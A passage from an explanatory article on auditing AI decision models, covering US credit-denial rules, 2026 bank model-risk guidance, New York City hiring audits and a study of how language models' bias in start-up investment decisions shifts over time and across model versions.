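The regulation makes bias easier to diagnose by giving deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct it. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this basis.

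US law regulates credit denials more strictly than the models behind them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The rule makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

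A lender with a glass-box model can read those factors from the model's curves. A lender with an opaque model has to rely on an attribution tool, and different tools can rank the factors differently. Even an accurate letter may hide unfairness, because the lender needn't explain why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a letter could correctly list "university attended" as a reason without revealing that the model penalized the applicant for having gone to a women's college.

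US bank regulators replaced their long-standing advice on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says banks generally validate a model before using it, and mentions interpretability measures as one way to assess its design. If a bank must use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A model that stops performing as expected may need adjustment, redevelopment or a correction to its outputs. The guidance applies these principles to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code or data.

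But the guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model that decides mortgage applications. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. A lender that uses a language model must still give reasons for a denial.

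### How long a verdict lasts

New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and accepts the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of a language model stays accurate that long. Facchini asked models to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied to suggest differences in sex, origin and education. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in all.

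Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name after a year. Facchini measured nine effects of a founder's traits on the amount invested. Founders from elite universities got about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and €13,000 more in 2026. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over those with white American names in 2025, but it had disappeared by 2026.

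Taken together, the nine effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). No individual change was significant under the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of founder names and for testing nine effects at once. So there is good evidence that the pattern of bias changed in this one model, but it doesn't show which biases changed. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it. A repeat five weeks after the second audit detected no change.

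Upgrading to a newer model didn't remove the bias. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, covering ten models from five companies, but its form varied. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

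Deployers may get little warning of such changes. Companies' promised notice before withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although their policies promised six. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change appeared in Google's changelog but not in the model's responses.

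A deployer that rents a model should therefore save its test cases and rerun them whenever the provider announces a change, and at regular intervals in case it makes one unannounced. Each of Facchini's runs took 5,400 short requests, which most companies could afford to repeat every month.

Running a model on one's own computers prevents unannounced changes to the model, but the cases it receives can still change. If the first hospital began printing tags in more wards, the tag might agree with the diagnosis in 70% of cases instead of 90%. The faulty model's accuracy would then fall from 94% to 84%, just below the doctors' 85%.
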